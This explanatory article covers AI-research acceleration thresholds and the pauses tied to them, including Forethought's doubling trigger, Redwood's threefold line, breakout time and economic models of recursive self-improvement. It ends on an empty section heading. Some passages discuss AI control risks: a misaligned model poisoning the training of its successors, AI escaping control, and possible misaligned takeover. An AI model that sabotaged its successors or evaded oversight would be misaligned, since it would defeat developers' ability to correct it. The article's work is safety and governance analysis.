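# Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and the pauses and restrictions tied to them

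## What it means for AI to speed up AI research, and how a threshold uses it

An acceleration threshold is a specified speed-up of AI research by AI that triggers a specified response. For example, a company might promise to stop developing new models once AI has doubled the pace of its research, unless it has strong security and monitoring in place by then. Researchers and AI companies have put forward such thresholds since 2023. Some are set at a doubling of pace, and a plan from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets its threshold at a tripling. The responses range from extra safeguards to a complete halt.

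### How AI research works, and where AI comes in

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work of building AI systems into four activities. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to try, design experiments (mostly by writing and debugging code and collecting data), run them on large numbers of chips, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. She writes code to train two small models, one on each mix, compares their scores and, if the new mix does better, tries again at a larger scale. Large experiments can take weeks or months, and computing power ("compute") is scarce, so she spends much of her time choosing which experiments to run.

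AI can shorten each of these steps, though not equally. Coding agents, which are language-model programs that write, run and correct code by themselves, have advanced the most. Chan and colleagues also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They found little data on how well AI can monitor large training runs. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

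A better model can help researchers find improvements sooner, which they build into the next model, and that model helps them more. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term differently. According to a research note from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, some apply it to any feedback at all, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others to a system that improves itself without people. The broad sense is more useful for discussing thresholds, with "full" recursive self-improvement reserved for the case where no human takes part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, avoids the term and examines when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI alone can keep progress accelerating without growth in human labour,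 training compute or other outside inputs.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and a loop can start before anyone sees an acceleration. A measured speed-up is therefore direct evidence of the current pace of research, but only indirect evidence of how that pace will change.

Research speed is singled out mainly because faster research leaves less time to respond to every other danger, including more direct ones such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If progress tripled in speed, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after six years' worth of progress at today's pace. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a more extreme case in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. If software improved ten times faster than it did then, he said,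 a decade of gains in training efficiency, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4, would fit into one year. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions may not speed up along with the technology. They add that AI could also speed up safety research and the development of defensive tools, and they consider it unclear whether acceleration would do good or harm overall.

### If-then commitments

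Acceleration thresholds are a special case of an older idea, the if-then commitment. In the general form given in Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. His example is a model that could guide someone with a college education but no relevant expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could deploy this model only where determined users reliably fail to get that advice. It would also have to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not meet these conditions would not deploy the model or even keep it.

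The commitment appeals partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away expects strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond some testing. Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky recommended that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he thought early versions might need an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to pull ahead.

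The idea of pausing AI development after failed safety tests took shape in 2023. That September, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stop training and deploying that model and similar ones. The developer would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related publications. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. They would all resume only after studying the capability, adding precautions and meeting certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers pause only because of public pressure. In another, they sign an agreement. In a third, a single auditor tests the models of several companies, all of which have agreed to pause if any model fails. In the strictest,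 the law requires both the tests and the pause. They saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle, since competitors who agree to pause their work may be breaking it.

They did not specify the danger threshold itself. They called it one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme, because a pause is so intrusive that it ought to be rare, while a missed danger could be catastrophic. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that phrase leaves the threshold undefined.

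Companies were taking a similar approach. Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI announced a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework. In November 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credited the approach to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

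In December 2024 Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to say where the "if" should sit. A tripwire is a capability that would call for strong and possibly costly protections. He looked for capabilities that have a plausible route to enormous damage, that call for protections too hard to improvise, that someone could in principle test for, and that might arrive fairly soon. Five of his six candidates concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion. The sixth is AI research, and a model can trip it in either of two ways:

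- It can do all the work of a top company's main capability research teams, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost.
- By any mechanism at all, it leads to a "dramatic acceleration" in the improvement of AI capabilities compared with the pace of 2022–2024.

Ability is a leading indicator of a speed-up, while measured acceleration is a lagging one, since the speed-up has begun by the time anyone can measure it. Karnofsky wanted both because AI might speed up research through strengths that people lack, without ever resembling a human researcher. He argued for including research at all because the leading teams had perhaps a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and a model able to stand in for them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands more. He called the worst outcomes, AI that escapes control and a sudden shift in the balance of power, "speculative and highly debatable",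 and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

### The six parts of an acceleration threshold

"Dramatic acceleration" is not yet something a company could be held to. Karnofsky treated specific figures as examples for each adopter to adjust, and an adopter would have to settle a good deal besides the figure. A warning sign in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* is short enough to take apart. If a lab has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, it should pause development unless it has adopted certain protective measures. With one detail that Davidson gave in his talk, the parts are these:

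- the quantity, which is software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms, data and training methods as opposed to more computing power;
- the multiple, which is two;
- the baseline, which in Davidson's version is the pace of 2020–2023;
- the duration, 18 months, which keeps one lucky quarter from setting off a pause;
- the judge, in this case the lab itself;
- the response, a pause unless the protections are ready.

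Changing any one of them can move the threshold a long way. The baseline is the easiest to overlook. It can be a past period, as here, or a counterfactual, meaning the same lab's pace over the same months without AI. Suppose that good ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI a lab would now progress at half its former pace, and that AI brings it back up to the old pace. The multiple is then one relative to the past, which triggers nothing, but two relative to the counterfactual, which requires the lab to pause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that rising automation is needed just to keep up the current pace.

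People can look up what happened in a past period, but comparing against one also counts speed-ups that AI didn't cause, such as those from a lab hiring twice as many people. That is why Forethought's version adds "plausibly due to AI". Comparing against a counterfactual isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe the counterfactual directly.

A clear forecasting question needs some of the same parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI is to advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. That question specifies a multiple of three, a baseline of 2018 to 2024, and a duration of two years. Their estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

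### Three quantities that people confuse

Most of the confusion about speed-ups is about which quantity is speeding up. Researcher productivity is how much work one researcher gets done. Software progress is how fast algorithms, data and training methods improve, and a common measure is how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Total AI progress adds the effect of using more compute. A large gain in researcher productivity can produce a much smaller gain in total progress, and the examples use simple arithmetic with illustrative figures to show roughly how much smaller.

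If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, a job that used to take 1 unit of time takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 units, so the researcher's productivity rises by a factor of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, productivity could rise at most fivefold, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Reviewing AI-written code may become part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic expects human review to hold up development if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

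Now take software progress. Researchers need compute for their experiments as well as labour, and doubling the labour does not double the number of chips. Economists often write this as

rate of software progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5,

where the exponents of one half mean that the two inputs matter equally. With compute held fixed, a threefold rate takes ninefold labour, since the square root of 9 is 3. The 3.6-fold gain in productivity, with the same number of researchers, raises software progress only about 1.9 times.

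The gain shrinks again when measured as total AI progress, because software is only part of it. In 2023 Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, with more compute driving the rest. If software progress triples while compute grows as before, the total goes from 0.5 + 0.5 to 1.5 + 0.5, so it only doubles. After all these reductions, the tenfold speed-up on 80% of the work makes total progress about 1.4 times as fast.

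"Three times faster" can therefore mean at least three different things. Each row below starts with a threefold gain in one quantity and shows the corresponding figures for the other two, under the same assumptions.

| Threefold gain in | Research labour | Software progress | Total AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Software progress | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Total AI progress | 25 | 5 | 3 |

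The labour needed depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody knows well. If the exponent were 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, tripling the rate of software progress would take almost five times the labour, but if the two were swapped, it would take about 39 times. METR's note describes the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

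Some people doubt that this kind of formula applies. Davidson reported that many economists had told him bottlenecks would limit the gain. In an extreme version of their view, no amount of extra research labour could speed up progress by more than a factor of two or three. Davidson thought the wait for large experiments was the strongest objection to a dramatic acceleration, but he didn't find it decisive, because abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, stop uninformative runs early and learn more from small experiments. If the extreme view is right, a threshold set above that limit would never be reached, however good AI became at research.

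## The threefold speed-up in Redwood Research's plan for a developer

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Josh Clymer of Redwood Research wrote a plan for Magma, an imagined AI company that takes the worst risks seriously and competes with companies that may not. Much of the advice depends on when AI causes a "meaningful" acceleration of AI software research. In a footnote, Clymer gives more than threefold as an example of "meaningful", and a developer could choose 2.5 or 4 instead and keep the rest of the plan.

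He puts the line there because he expects the value of slowing down to change at about that point. By then, AI would be good enough at research to do much of the safety work people would otherwise do, and capabilities would be advancing fast enough to make further racing much more dangerous.

### What changes at the line

Before it reaches the threshold, Magma builds more capable models about as fast as it can. If it fell behind, it would have weaker AI to use for safety work later, and less influence over governments and rivals.

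Magma spends most of its safety effort in this period on preparation. Its staff raise awareness of the risks, get ready to draw useful safety research out of AI systems, and lay the groundwork for extreme security, meaning protection that can keep even a capable state from stealing its models. The reason is that Clymer expects AI to speed up safety research later. If it works at ten times the pace of today's team, it will do a year of the team's current work in about five weeks. Securing data centres and informing politicians take a long time however much AI labour is available, so Magma has to start on them early.

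Once AI passes the line, Magma stops treating the race as its main business and turns towards one of three outcomes:

- It safely hands research over to AI, which then does the work of building and checking its successors.
- It joins a long pause that the leading developers coordinate among themselves or through governments.
- It gives up its own lead and lets others overtake it.

The same trigger can therefore lead Magma to halt or to keep building towards superintelligence. An outsider who learned that Magma had measured a 3.1-fold speed-up would know that its priorities were about to change, but not whether it was about to stop. Unlike Karnofsky's if-then commitments, which fix the required protections in advance, Clymer's plan lets Magma choose at the time. This makes the plan more adaptable but much harder to hold a company to.

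The least intuitive outcome is that the developer gives up its lead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call this "self immolation" in a 2026 roadmap for AI companies. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary of their draft, a company that stops improving its models can put all its resources into safety research and share the results with whoever builds the next systems. Stopping would also show governments and competitors that the company's fears are sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that competitors would use the research well, and they think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to give up the lead.

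### Other uses of the number three

Davidson's note for Forethought had also settled on a threefold speed-up of software progress, but he treats it as the danger itself. A twofold speed-up is his early warning and can trigger a pause. Under Redwood's plan, Magma would still be racing at that point.

Davidson gives more concrete reasons for the figure than Clymer does. He thinks a tripling would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. The ninefold labour in the previous section's table suggests an even higher share, because tasks that still need people could make up no more than a ninth of the work, leaving about 89% to AI. With a tripling, if the compute needed to train a model of given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would now halve every 4. Better training methods alone would then be worth an eightfold increase in compute each year, up from a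 doubling. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without any more compute, but starting from a far more capable system. He expects that progress might be even faster soon afterwards.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap also has a threefold threshold, which is the closest successor to Clymer's. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the preparation phase ends when AI either speeds up AI research labour more than threefold or can do virtually all of the job of a fairly senior research engineer working remotely in early 2025. A company could cross this threshold well before Davidson's, because this one measures labour and his measures software progress. After crossing it, the company keeps scaling rather than pausing, but tightens its controls on its own AI and uses that AI heavily for safety research.

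### Breakout time

Following the advice to race to the threshold before pausing would shorten what arms controllers call breakout time, which is how long a country that broke an agreement would need to get from its permitted position to a bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more, so that other countries could notice and respond. For AI, the equivalent is the time needed to get from the level at which developers paused to a dangerous one. Unlike enriched uranium, more capable models speed up the next stage of work, so a later pause leaves less time to catch anyone who carries on.

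Suppose a secret project would need 12 months at the ordinary pace of research to get from the paused models to dangerous ones. At three times that pace, it would need 4 months. If inspectors take three months to discover the project and governments take another three to act, they have six months to spare at the ordinary pace but are two months too late at the faster one.

Waiting for proof makes this worse. A developer that wants to see a normal year's worth of progress before it trusts the measurement would need four months at the tripled pace, which is as long as the breakout time.

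Even four months may be an overestimate, because the speed-up could grow beyond threefold during the project. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 for the first half of the progress and about 3 for the second. A party that broke a pause at the halfway point, using the chips available by then, would therefore need about three months to finish. Gan, an economist, chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario rather than estimating them from data. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because it depends only on AI getting better at AI research as it improves.

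In Gan's model, breakout time also shrinks during a pause, because companies and governments keep installing chips. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just stopped. If both then pause for two years while compute doubles every six months, that time falls to 5.74 months. A pause that starts with little time to spare would therefore also need chip limits or faster detection.

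How much this objection counts against Clymer's advice depends on who the rival is. A company that follows the same path as Magma, six months behind and using only its own research, will reach Magma's level six months after Magma does, whether Magma stops early or late. Magma therefore keeps its full lead over that company even if it races to the line. The objection applies when the rival starts from Magma's level, as a cheating partner in a joint pause would, or a state that had stolen Magma's models. The plan depends on Magma finishing its security work before it crosses the line, because otherwise its aggressive scaling may give a thief the AI that triples the pace of research.

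Real rivals are somewhere in between, because they learn from the leader without stealing its models outright. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. Gan builds the same one-year figure into his model, so his 12 months is not independent support for it. If the estimate is about right, part of what Magma gains by racing passes to its rivals. AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, and that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with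 a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

### The case for waiting

A leading developer can use its lead for a pause only once, and there is a good argument for using it late. The longer the developer waits, the more its AI can contribute to safety research during the pause, and the more closely the systems it can study resemble the dangerous ones.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reports one of Greenblatt's estimates, in which safety research speeds up by the AI research speed-up raised to the power 0.6. A threefold speed-up of AI research would then make safety research about 1.9 times as fast, so a six-month pause would yield roughly as much safety work as a year without AI help. If the company waits to pause until the speed-up is fifteenfold, which Greenblatt associates with AI that is superhuman at coding, safety research would run about five times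 as fast and the same six months would yield about two and a half years of work. The exponent is a guess, and he expects safety research to fall further behind at higher levels, as controlling AI and getting good work out of it become harder.

For this reason, Greenblatt and Larsen put their default pause well beyond the threefold speed-up. They would pause when AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, provided that the company can also make it trustworthy, and they would use the pause to make it so. Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up at that level is 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that range. In the earlier example, a fivefold speed-up cuts the 12 months to about ten weeks, and a hundredfold speed-up cuts it to under four days, which is too short for any inspection scheme to work.

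They can accept such a late stop because their roadmap is for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months and no international agreement to enforce. The plan is meant for bad circumstances, and they say its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* calls the explanation for this stopping point "pretty fuzzy" and adds an assumption the explanation seems to need, which is that the control methods the company is likely to have will keep the risk of catastrophe fairly low until AI reaches that level. If this assumption is wrong, the company may lose control of its models before the pause.

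Greenblatt and Larsen list exceptions. A company with a large lead can stop earlier and still have time left for a later pause. If security is so poor that a rival advances mainly by using leaked models and algorithms, a company that slows down early loses almost none of its lead, because the rival slows down too. A company might also stop early because it could not control a smarter AI, although Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some of that risk to save time for later.

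People who agree that a pause should come at the last reasonably safe moment can still disagree about whether that moment has already arrived. The AI Futures Project team is confident that developers should slow down sharply by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which the members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about starting now. Some think it would clearly do good on balance, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. Their plan for an international agreement allows development to go much further before a full halt. The halt comes in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

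The AI Futures Project also gives practical reasons for starting sooner, which apply to Magma too. Companies and regulators that have practised a moderate slowdown would be better at a severe one, and an early slowdown sets a precedent. A plan to wait may also never be carried out. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones while people are still arguing over whether it has reached the agreed one.

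## Forethought's proposal to pause when AI doubles software progress

Tom Davidson presented this proposal at Anthropic in September 2023, and the research organisation Forethought published it as a short note in March 2025. He proposes that companies with a Responsible Scaling Policy or similar treat AI that speeds up AI research as a dangerous capability, with its own tests and required protections. He sets the danger threshold at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A lab that waited for proof of a tripling would already have crossed that threshold, so he asks labs to act on earlier signs.

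### Why he thinks faster research is dangerous

Davidson mainly worries that AI that can do AI research would make very fast progress possible at about the same time that labs will need the most caution, when their systems start to surpass human experts at hacking, persuasion, strategy and research. He is most frightened by the possibility of fast software progress without any new chips, though he says it may well never happen.

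Today the need for chips slows the race between labs in two ways. A lab that wants much more compute has to wait for the next generation of chips or raise the money to buy more. Rivals can also estimate roughly how many chips a lab has and so rule out a sudden leap ahead, but they can't see its algorithms. If software alone could carry a lab far ahead in a few months, a careful lab couldn't tell whether a careless one was about to do it, and so would have a reason to hurry. Davidson added in his talk that even labs that trust each other might worry that a thief would steal a model from one of them and race ahead with it.

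He also worries that even a lab that does everything safely could end up in sole control of an AI workforce that outproduces millions of top experts. He thinks no private company has the legitimacy to put itself in that position, and that no single company should decide whether the world moves to superintelligence in one year or in ten.

### What sets off the pause

Forethought proposes that a lab pause if it measures a doubling of software progress or if a model passes a test on research tasks, unless the lab already has the protective measures in place.

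In the slides for his talk *AI accelerating AI progress*, Davidson defines the doubling as making 3 years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in under 18 months. For example, if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year in 2020–23, the threshold would be an eightfold fall in under 18 months. Under the proposal, the lab should measure progress every two months and count gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as from training algorithms.

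The yearly halving is only his example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects published estimates that include a threefold gain a year for the main training stage and a tenfold gain a year for all software. At those rates, three years of progress would mean a 27-fold or a 1,000-fold gain. A lab therefore has to measure past and present progress in the same way, because comparing a broad measure of today's gains with a narrow measure of earlier ones could show a doubling that never happened.

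The doubling counts only if AI is plausibly the cause. Davidson expects the cause to be obvious to people inside the lab, but recommends staff surveys and randomised trials to settle doubts and give outsiders evidence they can check. A trial would compare the productivity of researchers who have the new model with that of researchers who don't. It wouldn't measure software progress, so it can help show that AI caused a speed-up but not how large the speed-up is. A lab that sees the doubling but is unsure of the cause should still pause while it investigates.

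An 18-month average reacts slowly when the pace of progress is rising. If a lab's pace rises steadily from its old rate to three times that rate over 18 months, the average reaches double the old rate only on the day the lab reaches the danger line. In his note for Forethought, Davidson offers a faster threshold for cases where AI is very likely the cause: one year's worth of progress in six months. In the same example, the lab would meet that threshold after 12 months, at about 2.3 times the old pace. This gives the lab six more months to respond, but it needs stronger evidence about the cause and has less time to gather it.

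Neither version helps if one new model takes a lab from almost no speed-up to a dangerous one, so the test on research tasks is meant to cover that case. A lab might pick ten tasks from its own research and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own would not speed up progress much, though it might raise the pace by half. Testers should give the model the best tools available so that they don't underestimate it. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and still triple the pace, so it doesn't have to measure the speed-up itself.

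A model may pass the test and still seem harmless. The lab would then pause development, give the model to a few employees, and run a trial and a survey. If it decided to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months and write a new test that would trigger another pause. The risk is that a lab keeps replacing each test its models pass with a harder one. As a safeguard, Davidson would require every new test to meet the same standard of implausibility, but the lab itself would judge whether it does.

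A test made up of optimisation problems would lead to a pause much sooner than one made up of debugging problems. Company reports cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* show that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

### What a lab needs before it can continue

Davidson puts three protective measures first. The lab needs security that can keep out both a well-resourced state and the lab's own AI. It needs alignment, monitoring and limits on what its AI can do that together guarantee no misaligned model is "poisoning" development by tampering with the training of its successors to make them misaligned too. It also needs a responsible third party to sign off on the biggest decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. The sign-off is partly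 for the benefit of rivals, who would have less reason to rush if they knew that someone outside the lab could stop it from rushing.

These are requirements rather than methods, and he says much more work is needed. The pause lasts until the lab has the measures, however long that takes, and nobody can promise that a guarantee against sabotage will be ready by a given date. If AI doubles a lab's software progress before the lab has done this work, the pause could last for years.

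He is less sure of several further measures. One would have the lab use more than twice as much compute to run AI on alignment research as on capabilities research. He calls the ratio somewhat arbitrary and admits the two kinds of research may be hard to separate.

### The speed limit and its exception

Another measure is a limit on how fast the lab may develop AI. The lab would work out how quickly it could improve its overall capabilities while its existing safety procedures still worked, publish that speed, and promise not to exceed it. Suppose it has promised a full round of safety tests for every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and each round takes three months. Its limit would be a fourfold increase every three months, even if its AI made faster progress possible. A limit also leaves time for outside oversight,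 for unexpected risks to show up and for whistleblowers to speak. Davidson had no strong view on the right limit, but he thought no lab was ready for tenfold progress.

The lab may break the limit if keeping to it would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". How much this exception weakens the rule depends on what counts as proof that a competitor is less cautious. Davidson himself says that rivals' software progress is very hard to observe. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. If the standard of proof is high, a lab could seldom use the exception and would have to hold back even when it strongly suspected that a rival was rushing. Every lab could use the exception most of the time if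 any safety lapse by a rival counted as proof.

The meaning of "fall behind" matters as much. Suppose a careful lab leads by six months of ordinary progress and limits itself to 1.5 times the ordinary pace, while a reckless rival runs at three times. The rival gains 1.5 months of ordinary progress every month and catches up after four months. The limit slows the leader for those four months if the exception applies only once the rival has caught up, but never slows it if the leader may use the exception as soon as a forecast shows that it will lose its lead.

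The rule therefore keeps some force despite the exception only if a lab must first show actual evidence about its rival and use up its lead, and if someone other than the lab decides whether it has done so. The third party that signs off on rapid capability gains could make that decision. Davidson gives external oversight a higher priority than the speed limit, which is the right order, because without oversight the lab could ignore the limit whenever it wanted.

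A lab can get around the limit more simply by publishing a new policy with a higher one, even without a reckless rival. It could not do this if the waiting period were written into law. At best, under a voluntary policy, the lab would have to raise its limit in public, where others could ask what had changed.

Davidson makes no such exception for the pause itself. A lab with every protection in place could therefore speed up to stay ahead of a reckless rival, while a lab without them would have to stop and let the rival overtake it. One reason to treat them differently is that a thief could take the unprotected lab's models, or its own AI could sabotage them. But a lab that is losing a race is also the most tempted to break its promise to pause.

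### Whether a speed-up compounds

Davidson argues for acting when AI doubles the pace of software progress partly because progress may become much faster soon after the pace triples. That depends on whether better software speeds up further improvement more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down.

Davidson explained this with a toy example. One AI worker takes three months to write three research papers, which together double the efficiency of its code, so the same chips can run two workers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish it in two months, and progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows. The pace stays the same if the second doubling takes six papers, twice as many as the first.

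Economists describe the same thing with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort so far. A doubling of software then requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If research effort grows in step with software, there is twice as much of it available each time. Hence

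time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows what happens to a lab after a threefold speed-up cuts its software doubling time from 12 months to 4.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time for six doublings, if the first takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
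| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 39 months |
| 1.0 | the same time | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 18 months |

Six doublings would have taken 72 months at the old pace, so even with r at 0.8, the lab makes almost twice as much progress as it otherwise would have before the speed-up fades. Davidson makes the same point about temporary accelerations in his talk. A threshold can therefore be worth having even if no runaway acceleration follows.

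Under the same formula, if r is 1.2, a lab whose software doubles every 6 months would take about 18 months to reach a doubling every 4 months through compounding alone, which is useful warning. A sudden jump from one new model is the greater threat to Davidson's scheme, so the test on research tasks may matter more than the measured doubling.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1. In 2023 Davidson cited work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, on the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. The second doubling of efficiency seemed to take slightly less than twice the effort of the first, which puts r just over 1, but he warned that the data were very noisy and might not carry over to other kinds of AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement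 learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The estimates put much of the probability above 1, but they range from below 1 to above it. Ho and Whitfill consider the available measures of research input and output very imperfect.

### The argument from scarce computing power

The formula assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. In the past, labs added researchers and chips together, but in a software-only acceleration they would add AI researchers while the stock of chips stayed almost the same.

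If labour and compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula used earlier for research labour, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips multiplies total research effort by only 1.41. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so r has to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, and progress would slow down. This is the best argument against a software-only runaway, and it holds even if compute isn't an absolute barrier.

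It does assume that better software leaves the lab's chips no more useful for experiments. If more efficient algorithms let a lab run the same experiment on half the compute, a fixed stock of chips would behave like a growing one. But researchers may need larger experiments as the best models grow, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as unresolved. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of its co-authors, had studied how labs responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and experimental compute to estimate how well researchers can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. The paper suggests randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute teams get or, much more cheaply, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

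A reader of Davidson's transcript offered informal evidence for the compute bottleneck. Academic and open-source developers vastly outnumber the staff of the top labs but seem to make much less progress, presumably because they lack compute. The comparison is loose because a lab's AI researchers would have access to its code and past results, which outsiders lack. Davidson replies that many improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no large experiments. He also thinks a lab could shorten its training runs. With a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency, it could train the next model for one month instead of three and still keep a 3,333-fold improvement.

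Gundlach and colleagues raise a different difficulty in a 2025 study, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also discusses. They estimate that algorithms for the main training stage improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many algorithmic advances may therefore help only when a lab also trains with more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because labs kept scaling up, and a lab short of chips might look for others.

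### An estimate from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors try to quantify the whole feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. They then ask how much a one-point gain must help research to produce another one-point gain without more people or chips.

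They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each seem to have grown about threefold a year. On that assumption, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which has about the same effect as 15% more training compute. Based on the past relation between compute and scores, that raises the score by about one point. So the loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

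They estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. At that rate, each point leads to a little over half a point more, so the gains taper off unless people or chips are added.

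A feedback loop can speed up progress a great deal even if it is too weak to sustain itself. If each point of progress leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.56 times as many again, and so on, one point gained from new chips eventually becomes about 2.3. A lab could therefore reach the doubling that triggers Davidson's pause while its progress still depended on buying more chips.

The finding that the loop falls short depends on the assumptions. Staff reports probably overstate the gain, and faster researchers don't create more compute. If a fourfold gain in productivity only doubles total research effort, as the square-root formula implies, the figure drops to about 4% a point. But the figure could also be too low. Cunningham and his co-authors think the benefit per point is rising, which an average over 16 points would hide. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points,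 it would be about 19% a point, enough to sustain the loop. Using the tenfold estimate of yearly software progress instead of the threefold one would also make r about 2.1 and lower the requirement from 15% to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%.

The two METR researchers call the calibration "very loose" in their research note and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Passing the 15% mark would not guarantee one either, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the cost of that process, the total would only halve, far short of the eightfold fall in Davidson's example.

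## Anthropic's threshold, from automated junior researchers to doubled progress

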